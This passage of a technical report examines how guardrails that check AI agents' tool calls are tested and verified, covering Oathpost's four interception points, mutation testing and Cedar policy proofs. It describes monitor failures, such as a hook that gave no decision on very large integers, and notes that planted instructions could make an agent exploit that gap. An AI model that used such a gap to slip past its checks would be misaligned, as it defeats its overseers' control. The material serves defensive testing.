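The harm from stopping an agent also depends on how long it stops. An office might lose little in an hour but a great deal in a week. During an outage, it could let the agent keep reading records but block deletions, so that some work continues without risking the losses that are hardest to undo.

After Eisele extended the hook to more tools, it failed closed and blocked an edit to a permitted file, because the details of the edit were not in the field that the documentation named. Eisele fixed this by making the hook accept several field names. This fault appeared on the next attempt, whereas Eisele had found the earlier gap only by inspecting the tool calls of a session that seemed to have gone well.

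An operator should record missing verdicts separately. If the system blocks an action because the checker's answer was unusable, the block can look like a real refusal, as in the tests by Jing and colleagues. If the system instead allows actions that get no verdict (fail-open), a guardrail that has stopped working may look as though it has found nothing to block.

### Why observe-only modes exist

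In an observe-only mode, such as AWS's detect mode, even a correct verdict has no effect on the action, by design. Before enforcing a new rule, an operator can use this mode to find out how much legitimate work it would stop. An application may also use the filter's ratings to apply its own threshold. Developers built some controls to audit actions rather than stop them.

An operator may mistakenly think such a guardrail is blocking. When a Google Cloud customer uses the documented command to apply Model Armor across a project, the service starts in inspect-only mode. It blocks nothing until the customer runs a second command, and the customer can't view the results without enabling logging. Microsoft was more cautious with its main content filters. As of October 2024, customers needed approval to switch them to a mode that only annotated content.

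Operators also can't fully predict from observe-only mode what will happen under enforcement, because in that mode the agent carries out the flagged action and continues from there. Once the guardrail starts blocking, the agent may try another tool, ask the user for help or give up. The flagged actions can therefore help an operator estimate false blocks, but not how many tasks the agent will still complete.

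An operator can test whether blocking is on by sending an action that the policy must deny, as guardscope does before each run. Google's documentation suggests a similar test with a prompt that breaks the customer's rules. Passing either test shows that the guardrail blocks that action on that path while the checker is working. To learn what happens when there is no verdict, the operator has to repeat the test with the checker disconnected.

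## Testing whether several enforcement points agree

An organisation that wants to cover more of the routes through which an agent can act usually ends up with several interception points, such as a hook, a tool gateway and a network proxy. It writes one policy and expects the same result at each point. Sending one forbidden action through every point shows that each can block that action, but they may still disagree about other actions. To find such disagreements, developers need many test inputs and some evidence that their tests would detect a fault.

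### Differential, conformance and mutation testing

Differential testing doesn't require knowing the correct answers in advance. The office that clears out dated records could send thousands of deletion requests through both its hook and its gateway and look for any that get different verdicts. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested guard models this way by rewriting one tool call in several forms, and the developers of the Cedar policy language use the method on their authorizer. Differential testing misses faults that both programs share. If the hook and the gateway both read 03/07/2026 as 7 March when the office means 3 July, the test won't detect the error.

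Conformance testing compares a program with its specification, so somebody has to state the expected result of each test. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) evaluates a system that enforces policy between an agent and its tools. It runs its benchmark only after the released code has passed conformance tests, because "Benchmark success cannot cure a conformance failure". The tests also have to show that a matching policy changes what passes between the agent and the tool, which running every line of the code would not establish.

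Mutation testing measures how good the other tests are. A program makes one small change to the code, producing a mutant, and runs the tests on it. If a result changes, the tests have killed the mutant. Otherwise it survives. Suppose the office's rule denies deletion of records dated before 1 June, and a mutant changes this to "on or before 1 June". Tests with records from 7 March and 3 July would miss the change, and only a record dated 1 June would reveal it. Some survivors are equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original, so no test could kill them.

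Researchers have long used this method on access-control rules. According to *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023), they typically changed the policy and checked whether any test request got a different answer. Developers can also change the program that applies the policy. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) disabled five mechanisms, one at a time, in a system that governs agents. Each change made between 2 and 15 of the system's 43 tests fail, but the paper warns that five changes are too few to show that the tests are adequate.

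### One policy at four interception points

*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) applies all three methods to Oathpost, a system that checks AI agents' tool calls against a policy. Shaw built Oathpost, which sends every proposed action to one policy decision point from four places:

| Interception point | Where it sits | What it can describe | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---:|
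| SDK wrapper | Around each tool function, inside the agent's program | Every argument, but no network destination | 39.5 ms |
| Hook bridge | Behind a coding agent's hook | The tool and its input, and a path or web address for the agent's own file and web tools | 43.9 ms |
| Egress proxy | On the agent's network path | The destination and the main fields of the request | 54.7 ms |
| MCP gateway | In front of a tool server | The tool's name and arguments | 91.8 ms |

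The times come from one laptop, so they are useful mainly for comparing the four.

Shaw calls the program at each enforcement point a front end. It describes the proposed action to the decision point, waits for the answer, and then forwards or blocks the call. A front end is therefore an enforcer that also writes the description the checker uses to decide. It can omit an argument or change a number in that description, or forward a call that the decision point denied.

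The policy has rules about the caller's identity, permitted tools, argument values, destinations, call rates, and delegated authority. The decision point returns "allow" or "deny" with a verdict for every rule. It may also require changes to the arguments, such as removing an access key before the call goes out. It adds the decision to an audit log before it responds.

Shaw tests a property that compares the other three interception points with the SDK. Let *E(m)* be the set of cases that interception point *m* can describe to the decision point without changing what they ask, and let *out(m, c)* be the outcome when case *c* goes through *m*. The property is

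*out(m, c)* = *out(SDK, c)* for every *c* in *E(m)*.

The enforcement points must agree on all eight fields of the outcome, including the verdict of each rule, in order, and the argument rewrites. Two points that both deny a call can therefore still disagree. Under a second property, every call must leave exactly one event in the audit log that matches the exchange, and the tool may run only if the system allowed the call.

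The tests do not rely on a front end's own report of what it did. A recorder on the connection to the decision point captures each request and answer, and a dummy tool behind the front end records whether the call arrived. If the gateway reported a denial but forwarded the call anyway, the dummy tool's record would expose it. The test suite compares these records with the audit log and with what the caller experienced, on six axes:

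| Axis | What the suite checks |
|---|---|
| Cross-mode | Each interception point gives the same outcome as the SDK |
| Evidence | The front end passed on what the caller supplied, obeyed the answer and left one matching log entry |
| Expectation | The case gives the result its author intended |
| Engine consensus | The two policy engines inside the decision point agree |
| Observe/enforce | The decision is the same whether the policy is enforced or only observed |
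| Visibility | The gateway's list of tools shows exactly those the caller is authorised to use |

### Matching outcomes and five missing decisions

Oathpost's own suite supplied 180 cases that the decision point could evaluate. Shaw generated another 1,360 by combining the policy's rules with inputs that programs often handle differently, including very large numbers, look-alike characters and alternative spellings of network addresses. The generated cases had no expected results, so they could reveal only disagreements.

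Each full run sent 345 cases through the gateway, 1,173 through the proxy and 347 through the hook, and compared each result with the SDK's result for the same case. None of these 1,865 comparisons showed a difference in any of three runs.

Some of this agreement follows from the design, because all four enforcement points use the same decision point. Changing only the label that identifies the interception point never changed the decision. The comparison therefore mainly tests how the front ends describe actions and carry out decisions. A safety stack that combines checkers from several vendors can have mismatches in more places.

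The hook produced no decision in five generated cases, each of which had an integer of magnitude 2⁵³ or more in an argument that the policy limited to 100. When the same call went through the other three enforcement points, the decision point denied it and recorded the denial. The hook bridge never sent the request to the decision point.

The cause was a check on the size of the tool's input. To measure the size, the bridge wrote the input out with a library that produces canonical JSON. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines this form so that programs can hash and sign JSON data reliably, and it restricts the data to I-JSON, a stricter version of JSON. *The I-JSON Message Format* (Bray, 2015) specifies that a sender cannot expect a receiver to treat an integer beyond 2⁵³ − 1 as exact.

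The canonical JSON standard only recommends that integers stay within that range, but the library returned an error for any integer outside it. The bridge treated every library error as if the input had exceeded its limit of 4 MiB (about four million characters of plain English). It relied on the decision point to reject such input too, but the decision point accepted these integers and could apply the rule to them. The input's length did not cause the error, since the bridge handled a far larger number normally when the program stored it as a floating-point value.

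Canonical forms usually help prevent mismatches. Here the bridge needed a canonical form only to measure length, but the library accepted a narrower range of numbers, and that range determined whether the policy applied at all.

#### What happened to the call

Shaw then ran the bridge by itself with a simulated decision point that would deny every call. The result depended on the fail mode, the setting that makes a session fail open or fail closed:

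| Integer in the call | Fail-closed session | Fail-open session |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁵³ − 1 | Denied, with a recorded decision | Denied, with a recorded decision |
| 2⁵³ or more | Refused, with no recorded decision | No verdict, and a counter of missing decisions rose by one |

The fail-closed refusal prevented a miss, but the bridge reported the wrong reason, and an auditor would find no decision in the log. The same fault would also block a legitimate call with a long record number, even if the policy placed no limit on that number.

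In the fail-open session, the bridge returned nothing to the coding agent. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a hook that returns nothing does not approve the call, which continues through the agent's normal permission process. The developer might still see an approval prompt, but if a saved permission already covered the tool, the call would presumably run. Shaw did not test this last step with a real coding agent. The bridge also reported to the user that observe mode had let the call through, even when the policy was supposed to be enforced.

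Oathpost's roles fail open by default, even those set to enforce the policy, so an operator could turn enforcement on and still leave this gap. The agent chooses its own arguments, so planted instructions could make it include a large integer on purpose. The earlier argument for failing closed therefore applies here.

Shaw advises operators to make every enforcing role fail closed. That stops the misses but leaves the false blocks and missing records. For a full repair, the bridge would need to measure the input in a way that accepts every number the decision point accepts, or at least distinguish a number it can't write from an input that is too long. The flaw is in a development version, 0.1.0-dev, and Shaw names no corrected version.

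The suite's hand-written cases had not exposed the flaw because none contained such a large integer. An earlier check of large values had compared only the SDK and the proxy, which both handled them correctly.

### Cases that an interception point cannot carry

The property covers only cases that an interception point can describe faithfully. An ordinary web request, for example, has no field for the chain of people who delegated authority to the caller. The suite marks a case like this as "not expressible" and gives a reason. The 1,540 cases divided as follows:

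| Result | MCP gateway | Egress proxy | Hook bridge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same outcome as the SDK | 345 | 1,173 | 347 |
| Different outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No decision | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Not expressible, at least partly because of the front end | 317 | 367 | 331 |
| Not expressible, only because of the test adapter | 878 | 0 | 857 |

If the suite had counted inexpressible cases as agreements, the hook would have scored 1,535 out of 1,540 (99.7%), even though the suite compared outcomes for only 347 cases (22.5%). Counting inexpressible cases as disagreements would also mislead, because nobody observed two different outcomes for them. Patodiya made a similar separation in the test of agent frameworks.

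A test adapter is the code that feeds a case into a front end. The hook's adapter presented every tool as if it were on a remote server, although the bridge can work out a path or web address when a coding agent uses its own file or web tools. The suite therefore evaluated only 3 of the 859 destination cases through the hook, compared with 831 through the proxy. A better adapter could test more of them without any change to Oathpost. Shaw read the code to decide which limits came from the front ends and which from the adapters, so some of the 857 cases might turn out to be impossible to express for other reasons.

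In total, the hook could not carry 1,188 cases, or 77%. That figure is specific to this set of tests and would differ for another policy. More than half of the generated cases concerned destinations, where the hook's adapter was weakest. For rules about argument values, the suite evaluated 261 of 266 cases through the hook, and the other five were the large integers.

Some gaps also affect real use. If a request reaches the decision point without a destination, the decision point treats a rule about permitted destinations as not applicable and lets the call through. The SDK, gateway and hook all produce the same result, so a comparison between them passes. An operator who puts such a rule behind a gateway that supplies no destinations has no control over where calls go. The audit log shows that the rule did not apply, but someone has to read the log to notice.

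Shaw proposes a deployment check that lists the interception points where each rule can take effect. The same check would be useful for hooks. Anthropic says that a Claude Code hook matches none of a tool server's tools if the hook's matching pattern contains only the server's name. A rule behind that hook would never run.

Even a complete list would cover only actions that reach an interception point. Shaw assumes that every action reaches one and leaves actions that avoid them all to guardscope.

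### What the tests could detect

To test how well the suite detects faults, Shaw introduced ten kinds of fault into the three front ends, one kind at a time. Some faults could not affect some cases. For example, removing the arguments from a call that had none changes nothing. The suite flagged all 2,660 combinations of case and fault in which the fault could change something.

Most of this perfect score was guaranteed, because in 1,836 of the combinations the fault changed a field in the reported outcome that the suite compares directly. The other 824 are more informative, because in those the front end sent the decision point an incomplete description or did not follow its answer.

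The suite needs the recorded requests to detect some dropped arguments. Faults that dropped arguments affected 217 cases, and in 120 of these the outcome also differed from the SDK's. In the other 97, the outcome was unchanged, and the suite detected the fault only by comparing the request sent to the decision point with the original call.

Suppose the office temporarily forbids its agent to delete anything. A gateway that loses the date from each request would always return the right verdict. When the office lifts the ban and only the rule about 1 June remains, the gateway would start making errors, even though its code hasn't changed. Comparing requests would have found the fault during the ban. Similarly, when the proxy dropped the destination, comparing requests exposed the fault in all 131 cases, while comparing outcomes exposed it in only 46.

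#### Mutants of the front ends

Shaw also changed the source code of the front ends, producing 149 mutants. When the suite ran, 55 of them could not get a decision, usually because they had left a required field out of the request. Another 13 changed a decision, a rule's verdict or what happened to the action. Eight were visible only in the evidence, including one that gave the coding agent the original arguments instead of the rewritten ones. The suite's hand-written cases did not detect the remaining 73.

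Shaw concluded from reading the code that many survivors were in parts the adapters never ran or in fields that no rule used. Others showed real gaps. The hand-written cases could not detect when the gateway or the proxy omitted the field that records on whose authority a call is made, though some of the generated cases did. No case could detect a gateway that lost the details of a delegation, because the adapter never sent those details.

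Another group of survivors had lost a safeguard against ambiguous JSON, such as the check that rejects an object with two fields of the same name. The suite stores its cases as already parsed data, which cannot contain duplicate fields, so it could not detect the earlier example in which a checker keeps the first of two dates and a database keeps the last. A suite has to send raw text to find parser differentials like this one.

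#### Mutants of the policy engines

Two separate programs inside the decision point evaluate each request. One is written in Python, and the other is the Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose policy engine that runs rules Shaw wrote in OPA's own language, Rego. If the two disagree about which rules a request breaks, the decision point returns an error instead of a decision. While in use, Oathpost therefore runs a small differential test on every request.

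Shaw made 350 mutants of the engines and the code they share, of which 343 loaded and gave a result:

| Strongest sign of the change | Mutants | Share of those that loaded |
|---|---:|---:|
| The engines disagreed on at least one case | 228 | 66% |
| An engine failed, or the policy would not compile | 17 | 5% |
| Only an argument rewrite changed | 7 | 2% |
| Only a written expectation failed | 5 | 1% |
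| None (the mutant survived) | 86 | 25% |

The 25% is an upper limit on the share of harmful changes that the tests missed, since some survivors are equivalent mutants. Despite the 66% figure, disagreements could be hard to notice in use. Half of those 228 mutants caused a disagreement in 127 or fewer of the 1,539 cases, and 17 did so in exactly one. An operator might run an engine with one of these errors for a long time before a request exposed it.

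A disagreement between the engines stops a call only if the front end then refuses it. Under Oathpost's fail-open default, a disagreement should raise an alert but not block the call.

Oathpost's runtime check would have missed the seven mutants that changed only a rewrite, because it compares only the rules each engine found broken. As a result, a field that the policy requires to be removed could stay in the call. The test suite caught these mutants because it also compares the rewrites, and Shaw plans to add that comparison to Oathpost.

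### Why two engines can share an error

Oathpost's engines share some Python code that converts regular expressions to one dialect, expands lists of network addresses and parses file paths. If *h* is this preparation step and *f* and *g* are the two engines, the decision point compares *f(h(x))* with *g(h(x))*. An error in *h* can give both engines the same wrong input, and they may then agree on the wrong answer. In the office example, a shared step that read 7 March as 3 July would lead both engines to approve the deletion.

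Shaw had good reason to share this code, because two languages can interpret the same pattern differently, as the measurements of regular expressions showed. Without it, the engines would disagree over such differences even when both applied the policy sensibly, and the decision point would not reach a decision. Sharing more code reduces these false alarms but increases the number of errors that the comparison can't find.

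The mutants reflect this trade-off. Of 63 changes to the Python engine alone, 56 made the engines disagree and 3 survived. Of 108 changes to the shared code, 51 made them disagree and 38 survived. All five mutants that only a written expectation caught were in the shared code. An unknown number of the survivors are equivalent to the original code, so the difference between the two groups is only a rough measure of the risk.

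Removing all shared code would not make the engines' errors independent. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They tested 48 programs, written in three languages, on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

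Many of those programs contained the same geometry error. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Other errors came from an ambiguous passage in the specification. Using different languages did not prevent shared failures. In 81 of 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

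*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Taking the majority answer of three or five programs gave less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all of them. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language, so developers who ask one model to write a policy engine in two languages get less protection than they might expect.

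Several versions are still better than one. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Oathpost has only two engines, so it cannot take a majority vote and can detect an error only when their outputs differ. If the only possible outputs are "allow" and "deny", two wrong answers are always identical. Comparing the lists of broken rules gives Oathpost a better chance of detecting an error, because two engines can both be wrong and still list different rules. But if both apply the same misreading of the policy, only somebody who knows what the policy means can supply the right answer.

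### What a test suite should compare

Shaw designed Oathpost, its test suite, the policy and the faults, so the results show that the tests detect the kinds of fault that Shaw thought of. The requests were synthetic, and no real coding agent took part. The baseline was the request that the SDK would send, so the tests ran three of the four front ends but not the SDK's own wrapper. Other researchers can recompute the figures from the published data, but they can't repeat the experiments until Shaw releases the source code. The 1,865 matches are therefore weak evidence about any other product. The large-integer flaw still shows that the interception points did not always agree, because one clear counterexample is enough to establish that.

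The method is easier to apply to other systems than the numbers are. For each test action, a suite should record the request that reaches the checker, the checker's full answer, whether the tool ran, and the audit log entry. It should compare the request with the original action as well as comparing outcomes, because 97 of the dropped-argument faults could be found only by comparing the request with the action. The suite should count missing decisions and inexpressible cases separately, and repeat at least the cases without a decision under both fail modes.

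The suite also has to specify which field each program reads and which differences affect that program, because simpler ways of comparing messages make mistakes. In developing the test of agent frameworks, Patodiya tried two simple rules on 36 deliberate changes of meaning. Checking only that each message was valid caught none of them. Searching for the expected values anywhere in the message caught 24 but also rejected 3 of 12 harmless changes.

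Generated inputs and hand-written expectations find different faults. The generated cases exposed the flaw in the hook bridge but raised the number of engine mutants caught only from 243 to 249. They are most useful for testing around checks that a front end makes before it consults the decision point, such as limits on size or type, because those checks depend on assumptions about what the decision point will accept. The hand-written expectations caught errors in shared code that no comparison between the engines could reveal. Someone other than the engines' developer should write these expectations from the policy text.

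These tests are fast enough to run often. On Shaw's laptop, the hand-written cases took one to two minutes and the full set took about 12. Each of the two sets of mutants took about four hours of computing time, so a team might run them only after a major change to the front ends, the engines or the tests.

The office's suite should also run deletions against a copy of the database and compare the deleted records with the ones the checker approved. Shaw's dummy tool recorded whether a call arrived, but it could not show how the real tool would interpret the arguments. If the checker and the database parse dates in different orders, the office could lose protected records even when all four interception points agree and the log is complete.

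## Proving that a policy validator and an authorizer agree

Tests can miss an input on which two programs disagree, but a proof can cover every input if both programs can be described precisely enough. Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed Cedar, an open-source language for access rules, with such proofs in mind. Cedar's developers proved a theorem that links its validator, which checks policies before deployment, to its authorizer, which uses them to decide requests.

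### A small policy and its schema

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes the Cedar policy language and its tools. A Cedar policy permits or forbids requests based on the principal (whoever makes the request), the action, the resource it affects, and any further conditions. The authorizer, the program that decides requests, allows a request only if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does.

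A schema lists the types of principals and resources, the data attached to each, and the actions that apply to them. Before deployment, the validator checks the policies against the schema and rejects those that could fail in certain ways at run time.

Suppose the office stores each record's date as a whole number, so that 1 June 2026 is 20260601. Its schema could be:

```
entity Agent;
entity Record { date?: Long };
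action deleteRecord appliesTo { principal: Agent, resource: Record };
```

`Long` is Cedar's type for whole numbers, and the question mark means that a record may have no date. A first attempt at the deletion rule permits all deletions and then forbids those of earlier records:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"deleteRecord", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"deleteRecord", resource)
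when { resource.date < 20260601 };
```

If the agent asks to delete an undated record, the forbid policy raises an error because it has no date to read. The authorizer ignores any policy that raises an error, according to *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024). The permit policy still applies, so the agent can delete the record even if it is from May. An error in a forbid policy can therefore allow an action that the rule forbids, whereas an error in a permit policy can only cause a refusal.

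The validator catches this mistake. It rejects the forbid policy because the date is optional and the policy doesn't first check that it exists. The author can replace the last line with this one:

```
unless { resource has date && resource.date >= 20260601 };
```

The policy now forbids a deletion unless the record has a date and that date is 1 June or later. It passes validation, and the authorizer denies requests to delete undated records.

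### Errors that validation rules out

Cedar's developers call the link between the validator and the authorizer validation soundness. Cedar's current proof documentation states the theorem for a set of policies *P*, a schema *S*, a request *q*, and the data *D* that the authorizer receives with the request:

If *S* is well formed, the validator accepts *P* under *S*, and *q* and *D* both conform to *S*, then evaluating any policy in *P* gives true, false, or one of three kinds of error.

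A validated policy therefore can't fail by comparing a number with a piece of text, or by reading an attribute that an existing record lacks. The three errors that remain possible depend on values the validator doesn't have:

- The policy reads data about an entity, such as a person or a record, that is missing from *D*.
- A calculation gives a result outside the range of a 64-bit integer.
- A function for a special type of data receives an invalid value. Cedar's security documentation gives the example of an internet address in which one part has four digits.

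In 2024, Cutler and colleagues stated the theorem for a simplified version of the language and assumed that the data contained every entity named in a policy or request. The current theorem drops that assumption and lists a missing entity as a possible error, so operators know they still need to guard against it.

Missing data can still keep a forbid policy from taking effect. Suppose the office changes its schema so that every record must have a date. The validator then accepts the first version of the forbid policy. If the application omits the record from the data it sends, that policy raises a missing-entity error, the authorizer ignores it, and the deletion goes ahead. The revised policy would block the deletion, because Cedar evaluates `resource has date` as false when the record is missing.

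The theorem also requires the request and the data to conform to the schema. An application that validates its policies but never checks what it sends to the authorizer doesn't meet that condition.

Applications often fetch only part of their data for each decision, and a second theorem in Cedar's documentation covers this case. The validator can enforce a level, which limits how many links between entities a policy may follow. If the policies pass validation at a given level, the authorizer reaches the same decision from the data within that many links as it would from all the data.

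The developers also proved that the authorizer denies requests by default, that a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy, and that the order of the policies does not affect the decision. They proved, too, that the authorizer can skip policies irrelevant to a request without changing the decision.

### A proved model and the code that runs

All these theorems are about a model of Cedar written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that checks each step of a proof. Applications run a separate version written in Rust. To check that the two versions agree, the developers use differential testing, which runs both on the same random inputs and compares their outputs. Disselkoen and colleagues call this combination of proofs and tests verification-guided development.

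They considered running the Lean version directly, but few programmers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and debugging the code it generates would be hard. They also considered proving theorems about the Rust code, but the tools available in 2024 couldn't handle enough of the language. A separate model can also be much shorter and easier to read. The evaluator, authorizer and validator take about 1,700 lines in Lean, including supporting code, and 11,600 in Rust.

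The proofs are about 5,700 lines long, more than the model. Most of those lines are the validator's soundness proof, which took 18 person-days, according to AWS's open-source blog. Lean's checker could in principle contain a fault, but Lean's *Test "cedar"* shows several other checkers accepting the same proofs.

The developers test every target for six hours each day, running millions of inputs on most of them. If policies, data and requests were generated independently, they would rarely fit together, and the tests would mostly exercise error handling. The main generator therefore creates a schema first, then data that conform to it, then policies and requests that use those data. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions it produced in a typical run were just "true" or "false". A new generator for expressions reduced that share to 9.7%.

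Other tests check the Rust code without the model. For example, one prints a policy as text, parses the text, and checks that the result is the original policy. By early 2024, the two methods had found 25 defects:

| Method | What it examined | Defects found |
|---|---|---:|
| Proof | The validator | 4 |
| Random test | Whether the Rust and Lean authorizers agree | 6 |
| Random test | Whether the Rust and Lean validators agree | 4 |
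| Random test | Whether printing and parsing preserve a policy | 6 |
| Random test | Whether formatting preserves a policy | 2 |
| Random test | Whether validated policies avoid type errors | 3 |

One of the four defects found by proof was that the validator would never finish on certain inputs. The random tests had missed it because they were extremely unlikely to generate such an input.

Several of the disagreements between Rust and Lean were parser differentials. The Rust version accepted internet addresses containing octal (base 8) numbers, while the Lean model rejected them. The developers traced a fault to an outside software package for reading addresses and eventually replaced it with their own parser. In another case the model wrongly rejected a valid short form of an address. The two versions also measured the length of a text differently, since length can be counted in bytes, character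 codes or visible characters. The developers removed the length feature before release because it confused users more than it helped them.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine defects that the random tests missed, including the validator that never finished. Three involved inputs that the generators failed to produce, three involved malformed policies or schemas, and three were in functions that the tests never called. In the most worrying case, the Rust evaluator incorrectly implemented the operator that tests group membership, which many policies use to decide who has access. The developers have fixed all the defects on both lists.

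The parser has no Lean model, so the theorems apply only after the parser has turned the policy's text into a structure. The tests that compare Rust with Lean also start from structures rather than text. Random tests found 21 defects, six of them through a separate test of printing and parsing, so the parser is important even though the proof doesn't cover it.

### Comparing policies over every possible request

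A policy can pass validation and still permit too much. To find such errors, Cedar's analysis tools translate policies into logical formulas and give them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. A developer who edits a policy can use the solver to look for a request that the new version allows and the old one denies, and then for the reverse. If a search finds nothing, the solver has shown that no such request exists.

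AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, which announced the open-source version of these tools in 2025, gives four possible results:

| Request that only the new policies allow | Request that only the old policies allow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Equivalent |
| Exists | None | More permissive |
| None | Exists | Less permissive |
| Exists | Exists | Incomparable |

If someone changed `>=` to `>` in the office's forbid policy, the result would be "less permissive", and the solver would produce a request to delete a record dated 1 June, without anyone having to devise that test.

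In AWS's example, the developer of a photo-sharing application splits one long policy into three short ones. The original policy lets people view their own photos and any public photo. One of the new policies forbids access to private photos, which also stops owners from viewing theirs. The comparison shows that the new policies are less permissive.

Solvers can't answer every question about every language. Cedar's lack of general loops helps, but its groups can contain other groups, and no group may contain itself through a chain of memberships. Stating that rule for all possible groups would make the problem undecidable, so Cutler and colleagues state it only for the entities that a policy can reach, which is enough to get a correct answer.

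The translation was proved correct on paper in 2024. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) presents a proof in Lean that covers the full Cedar language and five analyses, including whether one set of policies implies another and whether two sets are equivalent. If the solver works correctly, each analysis finds a counterexample whenever one exists and never reports a false one. The framework took 158 hours to write and 505 hours to prove correct, after which writing and proving the five analyses took one working day. A demonstration tool built on the analyses found redundant or overlapping policies in three of Cedar's eight published example applications.

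Unlike the current soundness theorem, the analyses assume that every entity named in the policies, request or data is present. They would therefore treat the two versions of the office's forbid policy as equivalent if dates were required. But if the application left a record out of the data, the first version would let the agent delete that record and the second would not. An application that relies on an equivalence result must ensure that its data are complete.

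### Cedar in front of an agent's tools

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running AI agents. Its policy feature became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*. AgentCore's tool gateway sends each tool call to a policy engine, which denies the call unless a policy permits it.

AWS's *Schema constraints* explains how the service generates the Cedar schema from the descriptions that MCP tool servers provide. Each tool becomes an action, its arguments become typed data that policies can test, and the gateway is the resource. The principal is the authenticated user or AWS identity behind the call. Nobody has to copy the tools' names and argument types into the schema by hand, which removes one source of mismatch.

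AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how the service checks Cedar policies. When an administrator writes a rule in English, a language model drafts a policy, the validator checks it against the schema, and the analysis tools look for faults such as a condition that can never be true. When the administrator attaches policies to a gateway, the tools examine the whole set and reject it if they find a conflict. In one example, a policy permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, but another forbids all refunds under $500 for the same customers, so the first has no effect.

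The authorizer then decides whether to allow each tool call. When an agent requests the list of available tools, the gateway also uses Cedar to leave out any that the policies would always deny.

Other developers have adopted Cedar too. *Cedar Authorization* documents a TypeScript agent toolkit component that checks each tool call before it runs. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, writes that OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, is adopting Cedar partly because it allows policies to be compared. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, reports on another AWS service that uses automated reasoning to block tool calls.

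#### Rules about earlier actions

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it can't by itself require an approval before a sale or limit the total of several transfers. AWS therefore released Dogwood, a language that adds conditions on earlier events, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports. An interpreter checks these conditions against the event history and passes the results to Cedar as part of the request.

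Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and AWS's *Policy authoring guide* now names Dogwood as the language for AgentCore policies. However, Cedar's analysis tools don't support the conditions on earlier events that Dogwood adds. An organisation that uses these conditions can write rules it otherwise couldn't express, but it can no longer formally compare the resulting policies.

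These rules also depend on how the service records history. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the service records events by session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. A limit on the number of calls therefore applies to each session separately.

### Intentions, descriptions and deployed code

The AWS article on AgentCore says that organisations need "mathematical certainty that their policies will behave as intended". The solver can prove how a policy will behave, but someone still has to state the intention in a form it can check. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, for example, the text limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the policy permits only amounts below 500, so the authorizer would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The policy could still pass validation, and it is neither contradictory nor redundant.

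A comparison would expose the error only if someone had also written a correct policy. *AutoCedar* (2026) reduces such errors by deriving a formal target from reviewed documents before a language model writes the policy. When the validator or solver rejects a draft, the model receives the reason and any counterexample. In 200 cases with a reference policy, the result was equivalent to the reference in 89.0%, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. The remaining 11% had also gone through Cedar's checks, so translation with formal tools is more accurate but can still produce the wrong policy.

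It can be harder to notice that a rule doesn't do what its author intended when the rule covers a sequence of actions. InfoQ describes a $5,000 transfer limit that counts only completed transfers. If an agent requests three $2,000 transfers at the same moment, all three go through because none has finished when the engine checks the others. Counting requests instead of completed transfers blocks the third, which would bring the total to $6,000.

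Even with a correct policy, the authorizer decides based on a description of the action. The schema can require a date to be a whole number, but it can't guarantee that the number is the date the database will use. If the agent's program and the database read the parts of a date in different orders, the office can lose protected records even though the validator and authorizer both worked correctly. Cedar's security documentation makes users responsible for writing a schema that models their data correctly.

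AgentCore's Cedar policies can test the arguments of the tool call, but they can't define new types of entity, such as the office's records. If the deletion tool takes a record number instead of a date, an ordinary Cedar policy can't apply the rule about 1 June because it has no date to test. The office would have to add the date to the tool's arguments and have the tool confirm that it matches the record.

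Number formats can also differ. AgentCore limits decimal values to four decimal places and a specific range, according to AWS's list of limitations. A tool may accept numbers outside those limits, so an operator should test how the gateway handles them. The large-integer flaw that Shaw found arose from a similar difference.

Finally, the theorems are about the Lean model, and only tests connect that model to the Rust code. AWS claimed in its 2025 announcement that its proof ensured analysis results "exactly match how your policies will behave in production". That overstates the proof, because a defect in the Rust authorizer, like the one in the group operator, could make production behave differently. Torlak is more careful and lists the solver as a trusted component. The production analysis service is also a Rust version of the proved tools, and its developers test it against the Lean version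 every day.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) takes the approach that Cedar's developers rejected. Its guardrail for tool calls runs compiled versions of the Lean definitions that its theorems describe, so it doesn't need tests to check that separate code matches a model. The proofs cover rules about earlier events and the refusal of a call when an error occurs. Operators still have to trust Lean's compiler, along with the snapshot of the tool's data and the log of events that the rules use.

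## Designs that leave less room for disagreement

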